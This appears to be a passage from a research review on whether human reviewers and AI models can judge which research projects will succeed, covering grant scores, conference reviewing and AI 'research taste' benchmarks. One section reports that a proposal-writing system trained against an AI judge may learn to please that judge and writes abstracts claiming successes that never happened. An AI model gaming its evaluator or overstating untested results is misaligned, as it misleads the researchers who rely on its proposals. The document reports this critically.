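Grant reviewers come closer to judging problem selection, because they estimate the value of research before it begins. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer later patents. Li and Agha still found this link after controlling for applicants' publication records, previous grants and institutions, so the scores reflected more than applicants' reputations.

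Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the best 20%, and found that scores within this group were little better than chance at identifying the more productive grants.

The two results are compatible. With more than 100,000 grants, even a weak relationship between scores and outcomes is clear in the averages, but individual grants vary so much that the scores are little help in predicting which of two will do better. Choosing between two strong proposals is also harder than separating strong proposals from weak ones. Neither study could test the scores on weak proposals, because those never received a grant.

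### Range restriction

Statisticians call this problem range restriction. A study that includes only projects that reviewers liked cannot measure how skilled they were at rejecting the rest.

Suppose reviewers' scores correlate with the true value of proposals at 0.5, and a funder supports the best-scoring 10%. The average funded project will be 0.88 standard deviations better than the average proposal, which is a large gain. But the funded projects all have similar scores, so the correlation between score and value among them falls to about 0.23. The reviewers would pick the better of two proposals about 67% of the time across all proposals, but only about 57% of the time within the funded group. An analyst who saw only the funded projects might conclude that the reviewers had hardly any judgement.

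Including rejected proposals only partly solves the problem, because grants give scientists more money to do the work. Funded projects may therefore earn more citations even if reviewers chose them at random. A clean test would fund some proposals regardless of their scores.

Range restriction weakens the claim that peer review is useless, but it doesn't weaken Fang and colleagues' practical point. A funder that can support only one proposal in ten often has to choose among proposals in the top fifth, where scores distinguish poorly. Fang and Casadevall have proposed a lottery among applications that pass an initial review. Reviewers would still reject weak proposals, but funders would not have to rely on small differences between strong ones.

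In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 cancer research applications. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. But all 25 applications had won funding, either at once or after revision, so this is again evidence about strong proposals. Reviewers might agree much more about a typical set of applications that includes hopeless ones.

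### Two committees for the same papers

The NeurIPS machine learning conference has measured disagreement between reviewers across the full range of submissions. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of them. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers and rejected about 57% of those the other accepted. If decisions had been random, that figure would have been about 77%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (Beygelzimer et al., 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun.

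Disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. If each committee accepts the papers it rates highest and the ratings are normally distributed, the 2014 result implies a correlation of about 0.45 between the two committees' ratings. If the ratings correlated only because both committees could judge quality, and the rest was noise, each committee's ratings would correlate with quality at √0.45, or about 0.67. Each committee would then pick the better of two papers 73% of the time. If the committees also shared biases, such as a liking for fashionable topics, their accuracy would be lower.

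*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' quality scores for conference papers with the papers' later citations. The scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers. The researchers also traced rejected papers that had eventually appeared elsewhere, and among these, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

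Range restriction explains some of this contrast, because the accepted papers cover a narrower range of quality than the rejected ones. If scores correlated with log citations at 0.3 across all submissions, the correlation would fall to about 0.23 among the rejected papers and about 0.15 among the accepted ones. Range restriction alone would not reduce it to zero, so reviewers may really have been worse at judging the best papers. That would be a serious weakness in a field where a few papers account for most of the value. Conference reviewers also see a project's results, so their task is easier than choosing which project to start.

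### Skill at the three kinds of forecast

Pairwise accuracy allows a rough comparison of these results. The individual academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study ranked the arrangements with a correlation of about 0.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%. For grants, Li and Agha's 15% drop in citations implies a correlation of about 0.16 if log citations have a standard deviation of 1, which gives an accuracy of 55% among funded grants. If the NIH funded the best-scoring quarter of proposals, correcting for range restriction raises the correlation to about 0.31 and the accuracy to 60%.

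| Forecast | Forecasters | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a published finding will replicate | Groups in SCORE | 76% |
| Which arrangement will have the larger effect | One academic | 63% |
| Which arrangement will have the larger effect | Average of 208 academics | 78% |
| Which grant will earn more citations | NIH reviewers, funded grants only | 55% |
| Which grant will earn more citations | NIH reviewers, all proposals | 60% |

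The last two figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and citations are an imperfect measure of value. The figures for new experiments come from one well-understood task, and Viganola and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy can be much lower elsewhere. The replication figure also reflects the help forecasters got from the original statistics.

Even so, people seem to be much better at judging whether a finding will hold up than which project will matter. At 60%, NIH reviewers would match the weaker of the two judges in the earlier ten-project example, who achieved less than a third of the gain possible with perfect foresight. An AI system could therefore match experienced reviewers at judging which projects will matter and still choose poorly. A system that forecast replications as well as the best human groups might have learned mainly to rely on p-values.

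## Can AI predict which research will succeed or be influential?

By the rough estimate above, NIH reviewers would pick the more cited of two projects about 60% of the time. AI systems have taken similar tests, in which the correct answer is a later outcome, such as a paper's citation count, the journal that published it or the result of an experiment. Researchers can build many such tests because no panel has to judge the answers.

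Leading models could hardly predict citations in one test, but in another, a fairly small model with suitable training got 83% of pairs right. The tests differed in what the models read and in how their designers chose the papers.

### Ranking 38 papers by citation rate

*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure the research taste of language models, started with 200 papers from early 2024, each with at least 20 citations, on language models and reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers. It kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months.

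A language model condensed each abstract to its "core idea", leaving out the results. Another model compared the ideas in pairs, and the Elo rating system used in chess turned its choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or told them to consider only citations. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking, or roughly 68% pairwise accuracy, when it read whole introductions and methods sections, though these often discuss the results.

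*TastyBench* concludes that these models did not have superhuman taste. No people took the test, so it cannot show that the models were worse than people. It was also too small to detect modest skill reliably. With 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 60% judge from the ten-project example has a true correlation of 0.31, so the test would miss that judge's skill about half the time.

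### Training a judge on 720,341 pairs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count.

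They then trained existing language models to predict which paper in a pair had more citations from the titles, abstracts and dates. A model made eight attempts at each pair, writing out its reasoning every time. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and training made attempts that scored above the average for that pair more likely. If the eight attempts were all right or all wrong, the pair had no effect on training. Tong and colleagues call the trained models Scientific Judge.

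The main test used 1,000 new pairs of papers in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model scored a point only if it picked the more cited paper both times. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was not trained specifically for the task.

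| Model | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B model before training | 73.4% | 79.9% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 69.7% |
| 30B Scientific Judge | 83.5% | 89.7% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 81.6% |

Overall, Scientific Judge beat GPT-5.4 Thinking by only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. In computer science, the field closest to AI research, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better.

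The scoring rule makes some of the gains look larger than they are. A model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders for 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. Much of that improvement must have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

More importantly for problem selection, abstracts usually report results, so Scientific Judge was assessing finished research. Someone choosing a project knows only the idea. *TastyBench* removed the results, which made its task harder and more like choosing a project.

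### Could the judge be using shortcuts?

A model might score well because its training data showed which papers became famous. Tong and colleagues checked for this contamination with 904 pairs of papers from 2025, on which training raised the 30B model's score from 71.7% to 83.1%. On the 194 pairs from September to December, the score rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Contamination cannot explain this second rise, because those papers came out after the underlying model was released. Tong and colleagues did not run the check on GPT-5.4 Thinking, so contamination may have contributed to its score on the main test.

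A language model's memory of a paper may be a weak guide to the paper's citations in any case. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) measured how strongly a model remembered individual papers and found a rank correlation of 0.15 with their later citations, which is equivalent to picking the more cited of two papers about 55% of the time.

Scientific Judge could also have learned to recognise eminent authors by their subjects or style, and such authors' papers tend to attract more citations. Tong and colleagues therefore made 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, and another 245 in which the papers had very similar topics. Training still improved scores on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The judge must have learned something besides reputation and popular topics, although two papers by one scientist may still differ in their co-authors and computing budgets.

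Some of what the judge learned also carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 69.7% to 76.4% on the full test. Biology was harder, and the fully trained judge scored 70.6% on 160 pairs of biology preprints, up from 65.0%.

These checks do not address the weaknesses of citation counts. For the 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, between about 7 and 19 months after publication, which is too early to recognise many highly novel papers. Citation counts also miss work that people use without citing and projects that failed before publication.

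### How far apart are the papers?

The normal model used earlier shows how much a judge's score rises when a test leaves out close pairs. Suppose the true values of two projects differ by *d* standard deviations. A judge whose ratings correlate with value at *r* picks the better one with probability

*P*(*d*) = Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table applies this to the two judges from the ten-project example, who score 60% and 77% on random pairs.

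| Gap between the projects | 60% judge | 77% judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 55% | 66% |
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 68% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 99% |

Another of Tong and colleagues' tests shows how much this can matter. They paired machine learning papers whose review scores were in the top tenth of a conference's submissions with papers from the bottom tenth. Scientific Judge chose the higher-scoring paper in 88.5% of pairs. Typical papers from the two groups have scores about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so a judge that would get only 64% of random pairs right could do as well on this test.

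*MIRAI* (2026) cites an older result in the same range. Hirako and colleagues used the early language model BERT to predict citations for computational linguistics papers, and their rank correlation of 0.436 implies an accuracy of about 65% when close pairs are included.

It makes sense for these tests to leave out close pairs, because a difference of three citations means little. But laboratories and grant funders often have to choose between strong candidates. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that models could distinguish papers recommended by experts from others, but had much more trouble judging how good the recommended papers were.

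### Ideas written to please a judge

Tong and colleagues also used Scientific Judge to train a second system, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up project. Scientific Thinker writes eight proposals, and Scientific Judge compares each with the other seven, for a total of 28 comparisons. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that wins five of seven gets a reward of about 0.71. Training then makes Scientific Thinker more likely to write proposals similar to those with high rewards.

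A high score from the judge used in training would be weak evidence of better ideas, since the system might only have learned what that judge rates highly. Tong and colleagues instead used three other language models to compare the trained system's ideas with those of the original model. The trained 30B system won 81.5% of the comparisons. But like the judge, the three evaluators predicted which of two abstracts would attract more citations, and nobody carried out the projects.

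A further comparison suggests that much of the success comes from learning to produce what language models generally rate highly. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with an ordinary language model as the judge, one that had never trained on citations, the resulting system still won 73.0% of its comparisons. Training the judge on citations therefore accounts for less than a third of the rise from 50% to 81.5%.

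The proposals also had an unfair advantage over real research plans. Scientific Thinker writes each idea as the abstract of a finished paper, so the abstracts can report successes that never happened. One reported that a new, untested training method had found more correct answers on mathematics and coding problems. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the evaluators, preferred this idea partly because it was "better-branded".

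### Prizes, downloads and a composite score

Some benchmarks measure more than citations. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 215,928 pairs from 19 fields, and a model has to pick the item in each pair that had more impact. It uses seven measures of impact: citations, awards, patents, media attention, and the popularity of code, datasets and AI models. For the Nobel Prize, the model has to tell a scientist's prizewinning paper from another by the same person, which removes the effect of reputation. For most other measures, the higher-impact item must have at least twice the other's count. After fine-tuning (extra training on examples of a task), a model with 4 billion parameters had the best average score, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini.

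Contamination is a more serious problem here than in the tests on papers from 2025. The citation pairs date from 2001 to 2020, and a model may well have read about a Nobel-winning discovery many times. Each measure also has its own flaws. Journalists like surprising health claims, and a dataset can get many downloads because it is easy to use.

Combining several measures does not solve this. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers on a seven-part index of "academic taste". Citations make up 29.5% of the index, the journal's prestige 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries involved 10.1%, so a mathematician who solves a great problem alone scores lower for having no collaborators. Gao and colleagues weighted each part by how well it predicted citations and journal prestige.

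### Predicting where a paper will appear

Journal editors make a decision closer to problem selection, because they consider whether a question deserves attention. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether AI could learn from the outcomes of those decisions. Experts in eight fields sorted journals into four tiers. Gong and colleagues reduced recent articles from those journals to short pitches containing the research question and theory, but no methods or results. A judge had to name the journal's tier from the pitch, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

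In management research, they compared AI systems with two groups of people on 120 pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models without special training, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, average individual | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, average individual | 36.2% |
| The same editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

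The majority vote excludes 31 pitches on which the experts tied. Fine-tuning also worked in the other seven fields, where the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The untrained models scored very poorly here, but many of their errors came from how they used the rating scale. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. A model that could rank every pitch perfectly but rated them all "strong" would score only 25%. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches was better, untrained models were right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

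In the normal model, a judge that knew the tier boundaries and had 76% accuracy on such pairs could place roughly 43% of pitches in the correct tier, about as many as the experts' vote. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 placed 55.0% correctly, so roughly half of its lead over the untrained models comes from knowing the boundaries and the other half from ranking the pitches better.

Fine-tuned models may also have learned which topics suit which journals. A specialist subject could reveal that an article came from a lower-tier specialist journal, whatever the merit of the idea. Gong and colleagues argue that models without fine-tuning would have done better if surface clues were enough, but fine-tuning could be what teaches a model to use those clues. When they shortened the pitches further, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%,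 so at least the smaller model seems to have relied heavily on details of presentation.

Publication also depends on qualities that have little to do with choosing a problem. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that when a model's score for a finance paper was one standard deviation higher, the paper was 44% more likely to appear in one of three leading journals, after allowing for the authors' schools and records. For 41 accounting papers, the model's scores for correctness predicted publication in a leading journal, but its scores for originality and significance, which matter most for choosing problems, did not. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link between those two scores and publication, but GPT-5's scores followed the same pattern.

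Journal decisions are a limited proxy because they leave out research that authors never submitted and, in these datasets, research that no journal accepted. They also reflect editors' caution about risk.

### Which of two AI ideas works better?

Predicting experimental results avoids some of these problems, because scores show which method did better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. Language models were given descriptions of both methods, without the results, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was newer than the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1.

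Without fine-tuning, models did about as well as a coin toss. GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy after fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs and with access to summaries of older papers. The researchers also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 specialists in language processing, with five voting on each pair. The specialists got 22 right (48.9%) and the AI system got 29 right (64.4%). The seven-pair difference could be due to chance, and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each judgement.

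The method a paper proposes usually beats its rivals, because authors seldom publish a method that loses. A system could therefore score well by recognising the proposed method, without knowing why it worked. Wen and colleagues checked for several such clues and found that accuracy depended little on which method was newer. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other clues. Average accuracy was 81.3% when a clue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it did not, so the system used some of these clues but did not depend on them entirely.

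The study's most realistic test used 33 comparisons between existing methods and unpublished ideas, from which nobody had filtered out the failures. The system was right about 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two methods scored higher on public leaderboards. Their fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, was 77% accurate, compared with 61% for GPT-5. They included only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal distribution, this rule would exclude roughly the closest 43% of random pairs.

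A better benchmark score is an objective outcome, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark was worth improving on. The goal is fixed in every pair, so these tests measure the choice of method more than the choice of problem.

### Results in the laboratory sciences

Wen and colleagues describe BrainBench, from a 2025 neuroscience study by Luo and colleagues, as a test in which a judge sees two versions of a published abstract, one genuine and one with altered results, and has to pick the genuine one. Language models did better than human experts. Wen and colleagues consider the task easy, since even a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored over 80%. The ability could help a scientist decide which experiments are likely to be informative, but BrainBench does not test that decision, because the judge is given a full description of a study that somebody already thought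 worth doing and only has to choose between two results.

Models did much worse when they had to predict results in more detail. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. These figures are not comparable with pairwise accuracy, because guessing would seldom produce the right number.

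The experts were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Both rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Knowing which results are predictable helps a researcher decide which experiments to skip, and on this evidence the models could not identify those results.

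### Predictions by the latest models

Tests with the latest models have mostly involved small changes to AI systems. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed 288 changes to working solutions for eight data science competitions. Those models and others then read the code and predicted each new score before anyone saw the result.

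Claude Opus 5.5 made the most accurate forecasts. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 usable ideas, and its forecasts had an *R*² of 0.49 with the actual changes. *R*² is the square of the correlation, so *r* is 0.7, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 75%. By the formula for picking one project from many, choosing the idea it ranked highest would gain about 70% as much as choosing the best one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were somewhat less accurate.

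The test was easier than a real choice in one respect. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide range of outcomes, so they asked the proposers to make half of the ideas harmful but plausible, and those ideas usually lowered the score. A judge that could detect only whether an idea was meant to help would have correctly predicted the direction of roughly 74% of the changes. Real researchers hope all their ideas will help, so the outcomes vary less.

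Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Some underestimation is appropriate, because the Bayesian correction for the winner's curse calls for cautious forecasts. An ideal forecaster's ratio of predicted to actual change would equal *R*², or 0.49. The ratio for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so its forecasts were slightly too bold. If it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement would be about 0.8 on average.

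Larger experiments gave similar results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each untested change. Across five types of experiment, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the results, or about 68% pairwise accuracy. When it could read records of earlier experiments of the same type, the correlation rose to 0.77 and the accuracy to about 79%.

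In one set of experiments, the weakest of 13 models did better with the records than the strongest did without them. More reasoning helped much less than the records did. Records from other projects were also useful, but a judge had to know when they applied. For example, variants of Muon, a training algorithm, had usually improved other systems, so a simple statistical method predicted that one would improve a system that already used Muon. Opus 5 instead predicted a loss, and got its size almost exactly right.

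These forecasts help AI systems choose better experiments. Wang and colleagues gave a research system a budget of 24 experiments. Records from the same type of experiment raised its best result by 15.8%. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide which candidate solutions a research agent should run. The agent matched its usual 24-hour performance in about 15 hours. Its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

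All of this is evidence of tactical taste. The systems had a fixed goal and could quickly build records that improved later forecasts, but a laboratory deciding which problem to work on has far fewer past results to show a model.

### Why the scores differ so much

The table sets out the conditions behind the apparently conflicting results for pairs of ideas or papers.

| Outcome to predict | What the model read | Pairs included | Best untrained model | Best trained model |
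|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation rate, 38 papers | Core idea, no results | All | Little or no skill | Not tested |
| Citations, 1,000 pairs | Title and abstract, usually with results | At least twofold gap | 82% | 83% |
| Journal tier, management | Question and theory | Different tiers | 79% | 84% |
| AI methods compared in one paper | Method, no results | Clear winner across benchmarks | About 50% | 77% |
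| AI methods on a leaderboard | Method, no results | At least 0.8 standard deviations apart | 61% | 77% |

Training made the most difference when the model had to predict which AI method would work. One possible reason is that general-purpose models tend to favour ideas that sound good, and examples of failure correct this. But the model also needed enough knowledge of the field to learn from the examples. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

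Teaching models to explain their choices was less successful. Wen and colleagues' system's score fell from 77% to 48% when they trained it on its own written reasoning. Mule and colleagues' model scored 71% with explanations and 77% without, and Gong and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction. Scientific Judge, however, learned to predict citations while writing out its reasoning.

A model trained on past decisions can also go out of date. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It placed 46.7% in the correct tier, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. It also placed too many articles in the top tier, because journals had become harder to get into. AI research methods change much faster than those in management, so a model that judges AI research may need new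 examples far more often.

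## Do AI systems choose as experienced researchers do?

Citations, journal decisions and experimental results are available only after somebody has done the research, and most proposals never get that far. A tester can instead ask experienced researchers which project they would choose and check whether an AI system picks the same one. This comes closer to problem selection, because the judge sees only a plan. But experienced researchers often disagree. An AI system that chooses differently from them may be making mistakes, may value different things, or may have better judgement.

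### A test built from researchers' preferences

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of this kind for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, added questions of their own, and kept 45 in total. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, so the judges compared AI-written proposals only with one another.

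Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, scored it alone, met in pairs to discuss their disagreements, and then revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. All this took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues tested how reliable a preference was by comparing it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

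| Preferences compared, for proposals answering the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not raise agreement in general and seems to have helped only when researchers ended up strongly confident. Averaging two partners' original scores did not have the same effect. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons and the 83% from only 18, so both figures are rough estimates.

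For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of these pairs, the two proposals answered different questions.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one score at random for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. The higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. The match rate was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. It fell to 70% without the four most common proposals. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers, and one of them supplied 38, so the benchmark mostly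 measures how well a model matches a few people's taste.

The 77% is not the highest score a judge could get. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Agreement of 77% implies a *q* of about 87%, so a judge who always found the better proposal would match 87% of the benchmark's answers. By the same formula, the original 53% agreement implies a *q* of about 62%, roughly the same as the earlier estimate for NIH reviewers. Two people can therefore agree barely more often than chance even though each has some skill.

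### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers most often, on 60% of pairs, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. The average was 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%.

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best of them would also have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead alone is weak evidence of skill. Its improvement with more reasoning effort is more persuasive. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

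In the main test, models received the same instructions as the researchers and had to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. Fable 5 scored 60% with those instructions and 46% without them. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement, Fable 5 stayed at 60% and Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. Showing the models examples of past scores helped some and harmed others. The models often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

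Some of the models' errors had little to do with the merits of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted one model's stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Models more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the results from both orders.

Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, even though judges were instructed not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 matched the researchers only 31% of the time with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question is an easy fix and raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, but their accuracy was still close to chance. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs with different questions, scoring 69% with the questions visible, though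 selecting a model's best subset after seeing the results tends to overstate its ability.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' ratings of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty correlated more strongly with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but had little relation to the models' own preferences. The models could apparently recognise something that the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight when choosing.

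### Why experienced researchers disagree

Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
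| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Different views of how well the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, and more time and clearer writing could prevent most of these. Experiments could in principle settle the disagreements about what to expect. Only the 21% that came from weighing considerations differently are clearly differences in taste.

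*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences among seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher chose between proposals in 25 pairs. An AI system learned that person's preferences from 15 of the choices and was tested on the other ten. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs.

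However, learning individual preferences added little to the system's accuracy. Fan and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the system got it right with the options presented in both orders, and they gave more weight to choices the researcher had made confidently. A general model of researchers' preferences scored 0.680, and adapting it to each person raised the score to 0.693. With only 70 test choices, a gain this small could be due to chance. Most of what the system could predict was common to all the researchers, although their tastes do differ.

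### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested the smaller decision of what to do next in an investigation already under way. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that held up the work. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

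For these comparisons, Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Another researcher of equal skill would show the same pattern. Suppose the detours were the worst fifth of the researchers' choices and the strong moments were the best fifth. An equally skilled colleague would make a better choice in about 90% of the detours and 10% of the strong moments. These figures add up to 100%, as they would for any two equally extreme sets. Mythos Preview's 64% on the detours and the models' 20% on the strong moments add up to only 84%, which suggests that the models' judgement was still somewhat worse than the researchers'. The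 comparison is rough because Anthropic does not report how extreme the two sets were or give a separate figure for Mythos Preview on the strong moments.

The 20% also shows that the judge did not simply favour other Claude models. But the judge had information about where the researcher's step had led and none about where the model's step would have led, since nobody had tried it. The model's step might have caused a detour of its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models faced the same moments, and it is evidence of better tactical taste.

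### Choosing the next project

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested a larger decision, which research direction to pursue next. The study used 19 machine learning papers, published between December 2025 and February 2026, that recommended directions for future work. A model read a paper's goal and main results, then chose between one of that paper's recommendations and one from a similar paper. In one paper, for example, researchers had trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. They recommended giving the agents tools for following citations and judging sources, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

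Trehan and Chopra gave eight models 80 such choices, each in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, and the alternative both times in 15% to 36.2%. In the rest, the answer changed with the order. If those pairs count as half right, pairwise accuracy ranges from 55% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. Ten people who tried 23 of the pairs chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time, but most were not experienced researchers.

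A much simpler method, always choosing the direction whose text more closely resembled the project description, would have picked the authors' direction in 80% of pairs and beaten all the models. A high score on this test could therefore come from matching topics. The models do not seem to have relied on that. When they consistently chose the alternative, the authors' direction was the closer match 77% of the time, about the same as the 80% across all pairs.

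Trehan and Chopra do not count these choices as errors. Authors may recommend work that suits their own skills and interests, and the alternative might be the better project. As Alon's diagram shows, the best choice depends on who will do the work.

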